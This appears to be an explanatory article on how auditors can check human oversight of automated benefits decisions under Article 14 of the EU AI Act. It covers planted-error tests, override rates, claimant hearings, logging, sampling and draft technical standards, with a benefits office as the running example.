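An inspector visiting the benefits office needs to know the goal of its oversight before she can tell whether that oversight works. The table shows what she would look for under each goal.

| Goal | What the auditor asks | Evidence that would answer it | A practice that looks compliant but fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-oriented | Does the review leave fewer or less harmful wrong decisions than the software alone? | A test with known errors that counts both the errors caught and the correct recommendations overturned | Every caseworker has a training certificate and an override button, but nobody has measured what they catch |
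| Process-oriented | Could claimants put their case to someone able to change the result? | Interviews with refused claimants, waiting times, and the actual powers of the staff they spoke to | A friendly helpline whose staff can only explain the refusal letter |
| Accountability-oriented | Who knew about the problem, and who could have fixed it? | Records of decisions on purchasing, design and staffing, and of fault reports and the replies to them | A caseworker's name on every letter, but no record of who set his workload |

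Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce risk, so an inspector who enforces it would start with the output-oriented question.

### Planting errors to see who catches them

Reinvestigating 1,000 real claims to find 50 errors is expensive, so an auditor can create the errors herself instead. She puts together 1,000 test claims, some invented and some from old cases that the office has already investigated thoroughly. She has the software recommend the wrong result in 50 of them, then asks the caseworkers to review the whole set as usual.

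If caseworkers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. A regulator that wanted them to catch at least half of all errors could not be sure that this office had failed. With 200 planted errors and the same detection rate, the interval would be narrower, at about 33% to 47%.

The auditor must also count the correct recommendations that caseworkers overturn. If they overturn 28 of the 950, their review adds eight errors on balance. But the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from four fewer errors to 20 more, so even a test as large as a month's workload may not show whether the review helps. She could save time by mixing the 50 errors with only 50 correct recommendations, but caseworkers who find errors in half the files will soon read more carefully than they normally do.

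Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a test of this kind in a non-binding guideline on Article 14. Providers would build a "forced error" mode into their software that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and deployers would use it before launch and in training. In one example, a system for granting aid proposes an amount out of line with a family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because in live use it could cause real errors.

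However, people who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual. To get around this, the EDPS recommends following the example of Threat Image Projection in security screening, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The benefits office could do the same with invented claimants, provided the software never sent the letters or payments. Four planted errors a week would give it about 200 a year, but pooling the year's results could hide a sharp decline in detection after a software update in June.

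Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of. An error involving late wages would be particularly hard to plant, because nothing in the file shows that the recommendation is wrong, and someone would have to answer when a caseworker rings the invented employer. Unless the auditor arranges this, her test will credit caseworkers for reading payslips carefully but not for making the call that would have helped the woman with the late wages.

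### Why an override rate proves little

Counting overrides takes much less work, since the software can log them automatically. Spanish police use a system called Viogén to assess how much danger victims of domestic violence are in. Officers accepted its recommendations 95% of the time, according to an external audit that the EDPS cites. Like the caseworker's 98% agreement rate, that figure alone does not show whether the officers judged cases independently, because it does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

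Suppose two benefits offices use the same software, which makes 1,000 recommendations in each office and gets 50 wrong. Caseworkers in each office override 48 recommendations, a rate of 4.8%. In the first office, 45 of the overrides correct an error and three introduce one, which leaves eight wrong decisions. In the second, 20 correct an error and 28 introduce one, which leaves 58.

A low override rate may also reflect instructions from management. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An auditor would have learned more from the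 managers' instructions than from the override rate.

A compulsory minimum override rate would make matters worse, since caseworkers could meet it by overturning recommendations at random. The rate is more useful for helping auditors decide when to investigate. If one caseworker never overrides a recommendation, or the rate halves in a month, the auditor can pull the files and find out why.

### Did claimants reach someone who could change the result?

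An auditor checking the process should start with the claimants. She could ask 50 people the office recently refused whether they tried to speak to someone, how long it took and what that person could do. She would then compare their answers with the staff's actual powers. The woman with the late wages may remember a sympathetic conversation with an employee who could only add a note to her file.

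The share of refusals that change after a hearing is as ambiguous as the override rate. If the office hears 200 claimants fairly and all 200 refusals were correct, none should change. But if no hearing has changed a decision in two years, the auditor should check whether staff know they are allowed to change one.

She could also test this with an invented claimant who calls to explain that her wages arrived late and sends a letter from her employer to prove it. The office fails the test if nobody the claimant reaches can correct her record or pass her to someone who can, however politely they treat her.

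The EDPS wants organisations to collect feedback from affected people through surveys, appeals and anonymous reports, and to tell them how their comments changed the system. A claimant's survey answer may improve future versions of the software, which serves the output-oriented goal, but it does not oblige anyone to respond to her case. An appeal does oblige someone to respond, if the person hearing it can reverse the refusal.

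### Who knew, and who could have acted?

An accountability audit traces a failure back to the decisions that made it likely, which can include decisions made by people other than the employee who processed the file. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared, and often issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

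A record of who handled each notice would lead an investigator to those employees. To find out whether their managers should answer for the errors, she would need the targets, the names of the people who set them, and any warnings those people received. In the benefits office, the equivalent records would show who set the caseworkers' workload, when someone first reported the problem with late wages, who read the report, and whether the software company or the office could have corrected the problem.

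The EDPS warns against using operators as scapegoats. If a controller misses an alert, it wants the organisation to ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough. An auditor therefore has to check the organisation's alerts and procedures as well as the caseworker's signature.

### What logs can and cannot prove

A log can show that the software recommended refusal at 10:02 and that the caseworker confirmed it at 10:03. AESIA recommends recording both the system's proposal and the human's final action, which lets an auditor count overrides and find files that caseworkers closed within seconds. But if the payslips stayed open on the caseworker's screen for four minutes, the log does not show whether he read them.

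Logs may not be enough to settle even the simpler question of whether a human could have intervened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers a basic action log, which records what happened, when, and whether the system's rules permitted it. A human could have intervened only if somebody had the authority to stop the action at that moment and enough time to use it. If the log contains neither fact, analysing it cannot recover them.

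Janssen argues that a log can support a legal finding of this kind only if it also links events to legal categories, such as "protected data", and records how events relate to each other or to someone's authority. For each refusal, the benefits office would have to record which caseworker had the power to stop the letter, when that power began and ended, and when the letter went out. An auditor might then find that a two-day veto period fell on a weekend when nobody was working.

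Protecting a log from tampering shows that nobody changed the entries afterwards, but the entries may have been incomplete or false from the start. A log might list a caseworker as available to intervene when he had 400 other files to read. Janssen accepts that his additions are necessary but not sufficient, and he excludes patterns such as discrimination, which depend on many decisions taken together.

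Janssen's basic argument is hard to dispute, because investigators cannot learn from a record what it leaves out. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, since they can also interview staff and consult rotas. Janssen plans to test whether panels of experts reach more correct findings when a log contains the extra information, but has not reported any results.

### How to spend 100 hours

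Suppose the office has 100 hours of caseworkers' time a month for oversight, and the software marks 200 of the 1,000 claims for refusal. That is enough for either six minutes on every claim or a 30-minute conversation with each of the 200 claimants who face a refusal. Each plan looks negligent to someone with the other goal in mind, because six minutes is too short for a proper conversation, and the longer conversations leave 800 recommended approvals unchecked.

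Accountability takes time too. If caseworkers spend one minute per claim recording their reasons, that alone uses almost 17 of the 100 hours.

The hearings may still improve outputs more if wrongful refusals cause most of the harm, because claimants can supply facts missing from the files. Following AESIA's guideline would lead the office away from hearings. In the guideline's aid-granting example, an official can examine applications one by one and must validate the amount the system proposes for a family.

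Sampling offers a compromise. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen approvals for six minutes each would take caseworkers ten hours. This would shorten the hearing for each claimant who faces a refusal by only three minutes, to 27, and give the office some chance of noticing a recurring fault in the approvals.

The EDPS considers sampling practical for large numbers of decisions but warns that reviewers usually see a decision after it has taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends representative samples, closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and openness about the method. The delay and the missed errors would matter a great deal if the office sampled refusals, but they matter less if it samples only approvals, since a wrongly approved claimant still gets her money.

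### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum compare two ways auditors might check oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap and resembles how auditors already check many products. But an office could meet every item on the list even if its caseworkers caught none of the system's errors.

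A checklist also has no obvious end, because it could always specify more details, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into questions for developers of recruitment software. They leave empirical evaluation to future work. They also point out that a provider building on another company's general-purpose AI model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, so even a checklist can be hard to complete.

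The alternative is an experiment in which overseers use the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and whether their interventions are correct. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two kinds of explanation. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect this approach to give better evidence but require far more resources. The experiments require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a reliable conclusion may take several studies. Results from one setting may also not apply to another, since monitoring a self-driving car mainly requires staying alert for long periods, while overseeing hiring may require training in ethical reasoning.

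The paper leaves open whether an organisation should test again after every software update or change of staff, or only when there are signs of a problem. A later version, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, also lists this as a difficulty. Retesting seems clearly necessary if an update changes the software's recommendations or managers cut the review from six minutes to four, because the old result describes an arrangement that no longer exists. It is harder to decide when staff turnover should trigger a new test, because a large office that retested after every departure would never stop testing. Planting a few errors each week would at least show roughly when performance had changed.

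Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. It makes sense to begin with the checklist, because it can reveal some failures with very little work. For example, it can show that a refusal letter goes out even after the caseworker has marked it as wrong, without anyone having to plant 50 errors to find out. But a large authority that passes the checklist should still run an experiment.

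They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards. The benefits office could guard against this by publishing its goal and its pass mark before the test. It might promise that caseworkers will catch at least half of planted wrongful refusals and overturn no more than 1% of correct recommendations. The office could not then change those numbers after seeing the results, and the public could dispute them.

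### What official guidance asks for

The EDPS's paper mainly serves the output-oriented goal. It discusses a dozen mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that operators know what to do, that they have suitable tools for overriding the system, and that the system will hand unusual cases to a human. In one example, which closely resembles the case of the late wages, a welfare system should alert a human operator if income records conflict with declared income, but nobody should assume it will unless its designers have provided for this. An auditor can test the assumption by submitting a claim with conflicting income figures and checking whether the system alerts a caseworker. The EDPS also calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs, but proposes none.

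AESIA's guideline follows Article 14 paragraph by paragraph and covers more of the three goals. Its forced-error test serves the goal of preventing harmful outputs. Under the guideline, the aid-granting system should also tell rejected families in plain language why it rejected them and what they would need to qualify. This helps families contest a decision, although no human has to hear their objections.

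For accountability, AESIA lists 32 items of documentation and assigns them to the provider, the deployer or both. They include user manuals, the governance procedure and an explanation of how autonomous the system is. The item on forced errors covers only manuals that describe the function, and no item is a record of how many errors the staff caught. AESIA says elsewhere that deployers should analyse how people respond to the forced errors, but an office could still assemble the complete file without any evidence that its caseworkers prevent harm.

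The two bodies also differ on who should answer for a failure. In its discussion of automation bias, AESIA says that final responsibility lies with the people who interact with the system, but its introduction assigns responsibility to the people at the provider and the organisation using the system. An inspector who relied on the first statement might blame only the caseworker for a wrong refusal, which the EDPS warns against.

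AESIA goes beyond the Act by recommending a human in the loop for most high-risk uses. It advises against a human on the loop, by which it means someone who can reverse a decision only afterwards, because some harm is difficult to undo. That objection applies less to a caseworker who can veto a refusal before the letter goes out.

### Technical standards are still drafts

Technical standards could eventually matter more than this guidance. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the AI Act. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the first such standard is EN 18286:2026. It covers providers' quality management systems under Article 17, so it creates no presumption about human oversight.

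prEN 18229-1, the draft that many people associate with human oversight, no longer covers it. The entry by ISS, Serbia's standards institute, shows that the original scope included logging, transparency and human oversight, and AESIA's guideline still describes the draft that way. The current draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), deals only with logging. National standards bodies began formally reviewing it on 28 May 2026, and CEN expects to publish the final version in May 2027.

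Under this draft, logs should let an authority or the provider verify that a system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These logs are mainly evidence about the software. The draft's table of contents mentions the people who review results only in the part on remote biometric identification, so a log that met the standard might not show whether a benefits caseworker could have intervened. The storage rule for irreversible harm would help with accountability, because logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The woman with the late wages might lose her flat many months after the refusal, and would then need those records.

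A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comments until 7 October. DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft may therefore do more to improve the software company's interface than to give caseworkers enough time, which is the office's responsibility. An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on the same subject, and its comment period ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

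The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk would prevent one form of evasion, but they do not fill the gap. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission would assess connected systems as a whole if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A software company could not escape the oversight duties by using one program to read the payslips and another to recommend refusal. The Commission consulted on the draft from 19 May to 23 June, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports.
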